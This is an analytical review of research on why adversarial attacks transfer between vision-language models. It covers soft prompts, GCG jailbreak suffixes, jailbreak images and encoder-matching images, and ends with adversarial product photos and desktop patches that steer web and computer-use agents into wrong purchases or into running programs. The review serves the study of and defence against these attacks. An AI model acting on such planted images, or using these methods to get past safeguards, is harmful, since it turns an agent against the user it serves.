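f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network holds the same information in different coordinates. Let Q be a matrix that rotates or mirrors a list of H numbers without changing its length, and Q⁻¹ the matrix that undoes this. The second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped. Because (Qᵀa) · b always equals a · (Qb), its output is

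(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including an altered input x + δ. A data-space attack changes both outputs by f(x + δ) − f(x), so it harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers d to the representation itself. The outputs become

w · (φ(x) + d) = f(x) + w · d

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + d) = f(x) + w · (Qd)

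The harm is w · d in the first network and w · (Qd) in the second, which can differ completely. For example, if w = (3, 4) and φ(x) = (2, 1), the first network's output is 10. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network has representation (1, −2) and weights (4, −3), so its output is also 10. Adding d = (0.6, 0.8) to both representations raises the first output to 15 but leaves the second at 10, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. If Q were a half turn, the same d would lower the second output to 5.

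### How much harm survives a random rotation

An attacker whose d may have at most length ε does the most harm by pointing it in the direction of w. The harm is then ε|w| in the first network and ε(w · Qw)/|w| in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio

R = (w · Qw) / |w|²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q is random, the copy is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. R itself averages zero, because it is as often negative as positive. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

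√(2/(πH))

At 1,024 dimensions this is √(2/3,217), or 0.025. So the attack keeps about a fortieth of its strength on the second network, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction.

This average falls only with the square root of the dimension. The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially, because for any t between 0 and 1

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

| Dimensions | Average size of R | Upper limit on the chance that a tenth of the harm survives |
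|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.050 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 3 in a billion |

Weak transfer is therefore normal in this model, but an attacker with no limit on the size of d could make up for it. At 1,024 dimensions, multiplying d by 40 would restore the average harm, though the effect would still have the wrong sign half the time.

The data-space half of the proof is true by construction, because two networks that compute the same function must react identically to every input. CLIP and GPT-4o compute different functions, so whether an altered image fools both depends on how far those functions agree on altered images. The proof assumes full agreement. The other half is more informative. It shows that an internal attack may fail to transfer even between networks that behave identically, assuming that Q is random and unrelated to w. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that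 real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

### Classifiers with the same architecture

The first experiment used ResNet18, a small image classifier. Gupta and colleagues made universal perturbations and added them either to the pixels or to the numbers at one of the network's inner layers. Both kinds fooled the attacked network. The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly worse, on other classifiers. The inner-layer perturbations failed on other networks with the same architecture, even though their layers were the same size.

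This is the best controlled of the experiments, because the type of network stays the same and only the place of the attack changes. The inner-layer attack is a research tool rather than a practical threat, because someone who can only upload a picture cannot add numbers to a hidden layer.

### Soft prompts on language models

A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it. To make a soft prompt, an attacker optimises vectors directly instead of choosing tokens, then puts them in front of the request. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 such vectors on AdvBench to make a model agree to harmful requests. They attacked eight language models, grouped by whether their vectors contain 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, and tested transfer only within each group because the vectors don't fit models that use a different length.

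Soft prompts that worked on the attacked model hardly ever worked on another. But the optimisation was unstable, and some attempts failed even on the attacked model. Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions about language models.

To look for an exception, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model further on three datasets separately, saving it every 200 steps up to step 800. Together with the original, this gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred well among them, often with no loss of strength.

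To see whether alignment could explain the difference, they ran 100 web texts through pairs of models and compared the representations with two measures. One is the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same text. The other, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes how similar the texts are to one another within each model, then compares those similarities between the two models.

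| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | transfer |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never transfer |

Gupta and colleagues give little weight to the difference between the two measures, but it is informative. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the two networks in the proof would have a CKA of 1 and an average cosine near 0. Some of the independent pairs come close to that pattern, so they seem to organise texts in much the same way but in different coordinates. Because a soft prompt depends on the coordinates, CKA is a poor guide to whether an internal attack will transfer.

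*Simulated Ensemble Attack* found that adversarial images worked on further-trained descendants of a public VLM. *One Leak Away* (2025) uses the original model's internal representations to predict whether a text jailbreak will work on a further-trained version. With representations from the middle or later layers, the predictor was right about 75% of the time or more on versions of Llama 2 it was not trained on.

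### Text suffixes on vision-language models

For the third experiment, Gupta and colleagues used GCG, the text attack that had inspired the study of forty models. They took 16 Prismatic-style VLMs with safety-trained language models. For each of eight pairs, they optimised a suffix on the two models with 25 harmful requests and tried it on the other 14. Every suffix made some of the other VLMs give more harmful and helpful answers, though the size of the effect varied between targets.

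The successful suffixes did more than make the model start its answer with "Sure". They appear to weaken the refusal itself, which a jailbreak must do to work on a new model. Some made the target AdvBench wording less likely, yet the model still gave harmful answers in other words.

The contrast with jailbreak images is striking, but the VLMs received no image in this experiment. Their encoders and projectors played no part, so the experiment in effect tested the language models inside them. The 16 VLMs combine a few families of language model with three types of encoder, so some targets were probably closely related to the attacked pair. GCG had also transferred unevenly from Chameleon.

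Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested text jailbreaks on a larger scale, using 10,329 prompts and 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's representations. The more these neighbours overlapped between two models, the more similar the models were. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other when the models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

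The transfer of text jailbreaks, which are data-space attacks, depends on representations. This can still fit the distinction between data-space and representation-space attacks, because a rotation doesn't change which prompts are neighbours. The two networks in the proof would count as perfectly similar by this measure, and data-space attacks do transfer between them. Data-space attacks plausibly need two models to organise inputs alike, while representation-space attacks also need them to use the same coordinates.

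Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose, by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks made on the imitator then worked better on the original. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), a later version of the study, reports that jailbreaks transfer far more often when they give the model a persona than when they are written in a cipher. Both kinds reach the model as ordinary text, so attacking the input is not enough to ensure transfer.

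### Noise added after the projector

The last experiment concerns the vectors that carry a picture into the language model. Gupta and colleagues ran 100 small photographs through several VLMs and compared the representations as they left the encoder, after the projector, and in the language model's final layer. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar representations. By the final layer, the representations were very similar again among VLMs with the same language model.

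Gupta and colleagues then bypassed the encoder and projector. They optimised noise on the vectors a projector had produced from an image, so that the vectors jailbroke the language model, and fed the result into other VLMs at the same point. These attacks did transfer. They conclude that the projectors make the VLMs different enough to stop jailbreak images from transferring, while the language models are similar enough for an attack on one to work on another.

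Their summary describes this as transfer between VLMs whose representations align after the projector, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no pair had similar representations at that point. The attack bypasses the projectors, so its transfer depends on the language models responding similarly to the same vectors. The soft prompts had failed to transfer between independent language models, so the transfer here probably relied on VLMs with the same or closely related language models. The experiment supports the idea that the projector is an obstacle, but it doesn't produce an image that anyone could upload.

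Gupta and colleagues add that internal attacks might begin to transfer if larger models' representations converge. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, expect at least the gap between image and language representations to persist.

### Where an image belongs

An image is input data for the encoder, but the projector passes it to the language model as vectors that need not match any word, which makes it more like a soft prompt. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat a jailbreak image as behaving like a representation-space attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version of their study, contrasts images with text, which it describes as entering through a shared tokenizer.

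The contrast is less clear than it sounds. Llama and Gemma share the input text, just as all VLMs share the input pixels, but they have different tokenizers and turn tokens into different vectors. The proof doesn't put images on the internal side of the contrast either. If two VLMs computed the same function, a jailbreak image would work equally well on both even if their projectors differed, because each language model would compensate for its own projector. The low similarity after the projector doesn't settle the question, because VLMs with dissimilar vectors can still give the same correct description of an ordinary photograph.

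We could close the gap by also assuming that training makes each projector and language model work together on ordinary pictures but does little to constrain what they do with encoder outputs that no ordinary picture produces. Gupta and colleagues don't test this assumption, so what follows is inference.

Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers, a, b and c, and c is 0 for every ordinary picture. One projector passes (a, b + 5c) to the language model and another passes (a, b − 3c). The two projectors give the same output for every ordinary picture. An attacker who optimises through the first projector to raise the second number will use c, because each unit of c counts five times as much as a unit of b. The same image lowers that number in the VLM that uses the second projector. An attacker who matches the encoder's output to that of an ordinary picture changes only a and b, so both projectors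 pass the change on correctly.

This would explain why encoder matching can succeed where jailbreak images failed. Images like those Li and colleagues made with M-Attack imitate the encoder's output for a real picture. Every projector has learned to translate output of that kind, so the attacker doesn't need to know how a given projector does it. A jailbreak image has no real picture to imitate, so its optimisation can use whatever the surrogate's own projector and language model respond to.

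The example also suggests why ensembles didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues. If the encoder had a thousand unused numbers like c, attacking eight projectors at once would leave most of those numbers free, so success on all eight wouldn't make success on a ninth more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected that the number of possible images was the cause, and in this case it would matter because training leaves so many of the possible changes unconstrained.

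Encoder matching still has to transfer from the surrogate's encoder to the target's, and the argument about projectors doesn't cover this step. Transfer here would have to come from some resemblance between independently trained encoders, and it can easily fail. When SGHA-Attack, another method that matches pictures through CLIP, used B/32 as its only surrogate, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of at most 2% on six commercial models.

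### Results that strain the account

Gupta and colleagues note that some adversarial images do transfer between VLMs, and list three ways these differ from their own. Some contain meaningful content, some provoke toxic text instead of making the model follow harmful instructions, and some aim at one chosen output instead of working for many requests. The researchers do not determine which difference matters.

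Universality alone doesn't seem to prevent transfer. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues made a single perturbation that deceives various CLIP encoders and the VLMs built on them, across different pictures and tasks. The comparison with jailbreak images is loose, however, because a jailbreak image has to work for many requests rather than many pictures.

UltraBreak is a more direct challenge, because its universal jailbreak image worked to some extent on models with other projectors. Cui and colleagues blame earlier failures on overfitting. That explanation is compatible with the geometric account if their constraints on the image steer the search away from changes that only one projector passes on. In that case, a better optimiser can partly overcome a poor projector match, and Gupta and colleagues' general rule describes only what plain optimisation tends to find.

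Chameleon, which has no projector, poses another problem for the account. If its two sizes share a vocabulary of image tokens, as seems likely, a jailbreak image should count as a data-space attack and so transfer, yet the images that Rando and colleagues made on the smaller model never worked on the larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two models represent images too differently for the images to transfer, but they studied no models of this type. The case is weak evidence either way, because the larger Chameleon refused 98.8% of the harmful requests even without an attack.

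Geometry also may not explain the whole gap between the two kinds of attack, since a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal and a false description doesn't. To separate these explanations, one could train several projectors between the same frozen encoder and language model, starting each from different random values. The resulting VLMs would all have the same refusal training. If the projector is the obstacle, a jailbreak image made on one VLM should fail on the others, while an image whose encoder output matches that of a real picture should fool them all.

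## Do vision encoders converge, and does that explain transfer?

An image matched to its target on CLIP can fool an assistant only if the assistant's own vision component responds to it in much the same way. Such transfer would be less surprising if all good vision models came to represent pictures alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow more capable, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and captions are the shadows, and networks trained on either would come to model the world behind them.

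"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues mainly that fewer representations suit a network that has to solve many tasks than one that solves only a few. It adds that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two encoders may produce embeddings of different lengths and in different coordinates, so comparing them number by number makes no sense. Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. They embed the same pictures with both encoders, find the k nearest neighbours of each picture in each encoder, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. If A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for picture i, the mutual nearest-neighbour score for n pictures is

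(1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

This invented example uses five pictures and k = 2. The second encoder is more sensitive to colour and places a grey wolf near a grey lorry.

| Picture | Neighbours, first encoder | Neighbours, second encoder | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, lorry | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | lorry, dog | lorry, cat | 1 |
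| Lorry | car, dog | car, wolf | 1 |

The encoders share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated encoders would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 with so few pictures. With 1,000 pictures and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

Rotating an encoder's embeddings does not change the score. The score can also compare models across modalities (types of data such as images and text). A vision encoder embeds pictures, and a language model embeds their captions. The researchers then check whether the captions nearest to a given caption belong to the pictures nearest to its picture.

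### The evidence from 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues applied the measure to 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and grouped the models by how many tasks they solved. Neighbourhoods were more similar among models that solved more tasks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability, because the weak models also differ from the strong ones in architecture and training data. Seventeen of the models are vision transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINO. Nearly all the rest are small networks of an older type, many of them trained on synthetic pictures. Some of the disagreement among the weak models may arise because they learned from very different pictures.

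The choice of measure matters too. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairs of pictures, not just near neighbours, and found a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it hardly matters whether two models agree on how much an orange differs from Bill Gates.

### Objections from 2026

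*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can raise similarity scores by itself. One cause is width, the length d of the embeddings. If two models output unrelated random numbers for n samples, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 samples, that is 0.06 for embeddings of 64 numbers, 0.43 for 768 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real embeddings are less random, but CKA still makes wide models look more alike than they are. Width doesn't affect the chance level of the neighbour score, which depends only on k and n.

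Model depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the samples so that they no longer match, and repeating the whole analysis many times. If s is the real score and τ the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

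max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

The correction turns a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.43 into 0.12. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how all items are arranged.

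Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the neighbour score in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree just because both recognise broad categories. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose for the vision model and one of the same make for the language model.

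The objection applies mostly to comparisons between pictures and text. Agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) reports a top score of 0.143 between a vision and a language model and 0.538 between vision models on pictures with Wikipedia captions. Better captions raised the cross-modal score above 0.3, still well below the level within a modality.

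The higher figure is the relevant one because an attack on an image has to carry over from one vision encoder to another, but even the best-matched vision models share only about half of their neighbours. The vision models in that study were DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. None of them learned from captions, so we can't infer from the figure how similar they are to CLIP. The best match was also never between final layers, which may partly explain why PRAF-Attack gained so much from also matching intermediate layers.

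### Shared directions

A targeted attack moves an image's embedding from one place to another, so it also matters whether encoders agree on directions. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested this on 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. For each pair of models they found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of embeddings. They then computed

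cos( aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ )

where aᵢ and aⱼ are one model's embeddings of two items and bᵢ and bⱼ are the other model's. Between vision models, the average was 0.73 for directions from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", and about 0.45 for directions between individual pictures. The positions of the concepts themselves agreed less, at 0.41.

If the step from a dog to a cake points the same way in most encoders, an attack that moves an image in that direction in a CLIP surrogate is aimed in a useful direction for the others too. But Shang and colleagues also found that each model has a private component that doesn't align with other models, such as the fine visual detail that DINO captures. There would be no reason to expect an attack that relies on the surrogate's private component to transfer.

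Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used directions from one model to control another. They computed the internal direction that makes the text-only model Llama 3.1 more likely to produce a given word. They then took the step from "dog" to "elephant", rotated it into Qwen3-VL's coordinates, and added it to that model's patch vectors for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered "elephant". This fits the proof by Gupta and colleagues, in which an internal attack fails because the two networks use different coordinates. Murphy and Brostow could correct for the difference because they had access to the internals of both models, but someone attacking GPT or Claude doesn't have access to the target's internals.

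### Fooling GPT-4o without CLIP

All these studies used ordinary pictures. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing convergence with adversarial images when they ran their attack using only the small and base versions of DINOv2. These encoders learned without captions, so they can't share CLIP's way of matching pictures to text. The table lists the keyword scores alongside the attack success rates (ASR, at a threshold of 0.3).

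| Target model | ASR | A quarter of keywords | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 84% | 57% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 84% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 | 5% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

The results on GPT-4o and Gemini are what one would expect if vision models converge. The attack conveyed the main content of the chosen picture more than half the time, without help from captions or CLIP's weights.

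The failure on Claude 3.7 is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because patch size may also matter. Both DINOv2 encoders use 14-pixel patches, and two CLIP encoders with the same patch size did no better on Claude, at 6%. CLIP is trained with captions, so DINOv2's lack of them can't be the main reason for the failure. When Zhao and colleagues combined the base DINOv2 with three smaller CLIP encoders, two of them with 32-pixel patches, Claude's answers contained half the keywords in 41% of attempts. Their final set, with a large CLIP encoder in place of DINOv2, reached 32%. With 100 pairs, that difference could be chance, but including DINOv2 did no visible harm.

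The failure does rule out a simple version of the hypothesis, that all capable vision systems are alike enough for an image made on one to fool the rest. The same images fooled GPT-4o 18 times as often as Claude.

### Weak transfer between CLIP and DINOv2

Zhao and colleagues also included DINOv2 in their test of transfer between open encoders. They scored how similar the altered and chosen pictures were on each encoder. The table averages their results by family, excluding the encoder on which each image was made.

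| Images made on | Similarity on CLIP encoders | Similarity on DINOv2 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Six CLIP encoders | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Three DINOv2 encoders | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Adversarial images made on one family of encoders score lower on the other family. The drop seems uneven, since images made on DINOv2 score 0.32 on CLIP, while those made on CLIP score only 0.17 on DINOv2. Some of this asymmetry may be an artefact, because the test has no baseline for unaltered images. The missing baseline matters less when comparing images tested on the same family. On CLIP, images made on DINOv2 score 0.12 lower than those made on CLIP, and on DINOv2, images made on CLIP score 0.18 lower than those made on DINOv2.

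There is also some overlap between the families that the averages don't show. On LAION's B/16, images made on the small DINOv2 reach 0.45, while those made on OpenAI's L/14 reach 0.40. An encoder trained without captions can be a better stand-in for a CLIP encoder than another CLIP encoder is. This is hard to explain if transfer depends mainly on a shared training method.

Moderate similarity on CLIP evidently did not prevent the attack from fooling GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the test between open encoders used single surrogates and a simpler version of the attack. It still suggests that transfer to CLIP poorly predicts transfer to a commercial assistant.

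Zhang and colleagues, who developed Grounding-Driven Attack, found that different encoders give the most weight to different regions of the same picture. This is another obstacle to transfer, because an attack may use its allowed perturbation on a region that matters little to another encoder.

### Why agreement on photographs is not enough

Two encoders can agree on almost every photograph and still respond to altered images in unrelated ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that each encoder outputs a single number. Most of that number comes from a feature that both encoders detect, and this part varies by about 5,000 from picture to picture. The rest is a sum over the picture's 150,528 values. Each value contributes its distance from mid-grey multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01, with the signs drawn at random for each encoder.

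If a typical value lies 50 from mid-grey, the private part of an ordinary photograph comes to about

0.01 × 50 × √150,528 ≈ 194

This is small next to 5,000, so the two encoders would mostly agree on which pictures are neighbours. But an attacker who knows the first encoder's signs can shift every value by 16 in the direction that raises its output, which adds

0.01 × 16 × 150,528 ≈ 24,084

On the second encoder, which has different signs, the same shifts mostly cancel out and typically change the output by about 62. The attack therefore greatly changes the first encoder's output and barely affects the second's, even though the two would look nearly identical in a neighbour test on photographs.

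Random crops, which weaken patterns tied to one exact position, would leave the attacker little to gain from the private part.

AttackVLM and M-Attack both used CLIP encoders as surrogates against GPT-4o, but AttackVLM succeeded 2% of the time and M-Attack 95%. The similarity between CLIP and GPT-4o was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. At most, convergence provides common features that an attack can exploit, and whether an attack exploits them depends on its method.

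*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the brain's response to pictures, raises the same problem with similarity scores. These scores do not directly test whether image changes that preserve one model's response also preserve another's. Such agreement can hold in only one direction. A neighbour score is the same in both directions, so it couldn't predict an asymmetry in transfer.

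Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, use convergence between encoders to detect manipulated images. They compared eight independently trained models, from families that include CLIP and DINOv2, and found substantial agreement on ordinary photographs. Versions of the same architectures with random weights showed almost no agreement. Their defence runs an image through a suspect encoder and several trusted ones, and treats disagreement as a sign of manipulation. They designed it mainly for encoders that someone has secretly tampered with, but also tested it on adversarial images. An image optimised on an ensemble should be harder to catch this way, because the attacker has already made several encoders agree on the wrong content.

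### Measuring similarity and transfer together

A proper test would measure both similarity and transfer on the same set of models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* did this for text jailbreaks on language models and found that shared neighbours helped predict success. The closest equivalent for images is *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which compares versions of LLaVA-1.5 that have the same projector and language model but different vision encoders. One encoder is the ordinary CLIP, and the others were trained to resist adversarial images.

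The similarity measure in that study compares the encoders' sensitivity to adversarial changes, not how they arrange photographs relative to one another. CLIP's sensitivity had almost nothing in common with that of the resistant encoders, and images made on CLIP transferred poorly to them. The resistant encoders were more alike in their sensitivity, and images transferred better among them. Transfer therefore went along with similarity in the encoders' weaknesses.

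The result is stronger evidence because the encoders share a projector. If one projector works with all of them, their outputs for ordinary pictures must be nearly interchangeable. CLIP and the resistant encoders would then produce similar outputs for photographs but have unrelated weaknesses, much like the two encoders in the invented example. The attacks were untargeted and used a small budget of ε = 4, so the pattern may not hold for images like M-Attack's.

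No study has measured similarity and transfer together with a commercial assistant as the target. Outsiders can't compute a neighbour score for GPT or Claude in the usual way, because they never see the embeddings. They could ask an assistant which of several pictures are most alike and compare its choices with an encoder's, but its answers would depend on its language model as well as its vision encoder.

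Changes between model generations test this indirectly. If vision systems became more alike as they became more capable, and this similarity made attacks transfer better, newer assistants should be easier to fool. The reversal between Claude and GPT fits this prediction for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's. The reversal persists in the newest tests, where M-Attack succeeded 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra.

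### Common ancestry

A simpler explanation is that commercial encoders are related to CLIP. A developer could have started from CLIP's weights, trained on the same kind of web pictures and captions, or chosen a similar vision transformer. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because developers keep these details secret.

Inherited weights do not guarantee transfer. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that images made on the encoders inside two open vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, rarely fooled other models, even though Qwen-VL's encoder is a version of CLIP. The paper attributes this to the further training the encoders received inside those models, and notes that the patch vectors of LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL form separate clusters. The clusters are weak evidence, because two encoders that differ only by a rotation could form separate clusters too. These attacks also used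 the further-trained encoders against other models, while an attacker who uses CLIP against an assistant may be targeting an encoder that was itself trained from CLIP. Transfer can fail in that direction too. In the tests in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, plain jailbreak images stopped working altogether once the target's encoder had received further training.

OpenAI created CLIP, and if GPT-4o inherited CLIP's weights, it should be more vulnerable than Gemini to images made on CLIP in particular. The evidence is inconsistent. The attack success rate was 10 points higher on GPT-4o than on Gemini for images made on DINOv2, and 2 to 20 points higher for images made on the three pairs of CLIP encoders.

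Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. DINOv2's success shows that the surrogate doesn't need to be trained on captions, but its training pictures may still resemble those that commercial developers use. This explanation is also compatible with convergence, since learning from the same pictures would tend to make models alike. To separate the two, researchers could train encoders of the same design on collections with no pictures or sources in common and test whether attacks still transfer between them.

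The role of architecture is just as uncertain, because the surrogates in the successful attacks on commercial assistants were vision transformers, which split images into patches. Making an attack only on networks that don't use patches, such as ResNet-50, would test whether transfer depends on that design. If the attack didn't transfer, the earlier ones might have worked because the models split up and process images in similar ways, rather than because they share a representation of the world.

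## Transferred images against web and computer-use agents

An agent is a model that carries out a user's task step by step through software, for example by clicking, typing or placing an order. Web and computer-use agents mostly receive the screen as screenshots. A seller on a shopping site can't change the agent or the user's request, but can upload a product photo. If the photo fools the agent, the user may get the wrong product without ever seeing the picture.

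An adversarial image succeeds against an agent only if the agent misreads the image and then acts on the misreading. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats an agent as a chain of components and measures how much of an attack gets through each one. If 80% of image captions carry the attacker's message and the next component acts on half of those, at most 40% of attacks can succeed.

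### Two hundred tasks on three websites

Wu and colleagues worked in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. They built 200 tasks, each based on one that a strong agent could already complete. For each, they picked an image or text that the agent encountered along the way and gave the attacker a goal that conflicted with the original task. The goal was either to mislead the agent about a detail, such as a colour or price, or to make it take an action, such as adding an item to the cart. A script checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached.

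The attacker could alter one picture, with a perturbation limit of about ε = 16, and the picture filled less than 5% of the screenshot. Every run started on the page that contained the picture, so the results measure how often the attack works once an agent sees it, not how often an agent would come across it.

Some agents use a captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Captioners are often open models, so an attacker can optimise an image directly on them. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the main model.

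| What the attacker alters | Captions the agent uses | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the listing | – | 40% |
| Picture, optimised on the captioner | From the open captioner | 31% |
| Picture, optimised on four CLIP encoders | From GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Picture, optimised on four CLIP encoders | None | 10% |

In the captioner attack, the attacker has the captioner's weights and uses an image to make it output a chosen text, so the attack involves no transfer between vision models. This worked for 92% of captions. GPT-4o then receives the text as part of its input, so the image works like a written instruction. The attack succeeded much more often against GPT-4V (67%) than against GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

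The last two rows do test transfer from CLIP. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them contained what the attacker wanted, but only 19% of the attacks succeeded.

### A small picture on a busy page

To find out why the success rate was only 10% without captions, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank page, with the first one altered, and asked the model to choose the first picture that fitted the attacker's description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the page, and sometimes added text about the original pictures.

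| Picture size | Page size | No text | Text about the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 2,048 pixels | 29% | 13% |
| 256 pixels | 2,048 pixels | 40% | 33% |
| 128 pixels | 512 pixels | 45% | 22% |
| 256 pixels | 512 pixels | 55% | 38% |

Truthful text weakened the attack at every picture size, and larger pictures fooled the model more often. With text present, a 256-pixel picture on a large page fooled the model more often than a 128-pixel picture on a small page, even though it filled a smaller share of the page. So the picture's absolute size seems to matter as well as its share of the page. Wu and colleagues expect phone apps to be more vulnerable because they show fewer and relatively larger pictures.

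Resizing the altered picture before showing it to GPT-4V made little difference. The resolution used during optimisation mattered more, and a low resolution worked best. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is easier with a larger image.

When GPT-4V saw the pictures alone, it gave captions equivalent to the attacker's text for 71% of them. The rate was 9% to 31% when the attack used a single CLIP encoder. The 71% is surprisingly high because matching pictures with text had transferred poorly in AttackVLM. One reason is that the attack also pushes the picture away from a description of the original. Without this step, the rate fell to 46%. Many of the goals also involved changing only one feature, such as the colour of a phone, which is easier than making a dog look like a cake.

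### From seeing to choosing

An agent may misread a product's photo and still prefer another product. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured both misreading and preference in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*. They optimised images on an ensemble of 19 CLIP-type encoders with ε = 8. The images changed what GPT-4o reported seeing in 65.8% of cases, for example from an apple to an orange.

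Changing a model's choice was harder. On pages with eight items, altering the target item's photo raised the item's selection rate from 11.8% to 18.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% with Qwen2.5-VL. If this test had about 100 rounds, like the main experiment, chance could explain the rise with GPT-4.1.

The target image is also less clear. An attacker who wants an apple to look like an orange can aim for a picture of an orange, but no single picture depicts "the product this agent will prefer". Jiang and colleagues tried various target concepts on an open model and found that general ones, such as the best item in its category, worked better than specific ones.

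Most of the effect came from rewriting the product description. In the shopping test, GPT-4.1 chose the target 67% of the time when only the text was altered and 71% when the photo was altered too. In the film test, the rate was 59% with or without the altered picture.

### Patches that make an agent run a program

The attacks described so far mislead an agent about a product. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to take over agents that control a whole Windows computer. They hid a perturbation in part of a desktop wallpaper or in a picture posted on social media. When the agent took a screenshot, the perturbation was supposed to make it write a short program, which the agent's software would then run. One program filled the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

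The patch covered about a seventh of the screen, far more than the product photos in VisualWebArena, but it had to still work after more processing. A screen parser first draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements and lists them as text, and the software then resizes the screenshot for the VLM. Aichberger and colleagues kept the patch clear of the boxes and approximated the resizing step during optimisation.

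The patches were optimised on whole VLMs from the Llama 3.2 family. A patch made for one request on one screen worked on many new requests but never on a new screen. Patches made for 12 requests and 12 screens at once generalised much better. The table covers generating text by always taking the most likely token and by sampling tokens according to their probabilities.

| New to the patch | Likeliest token | Random draws |
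|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
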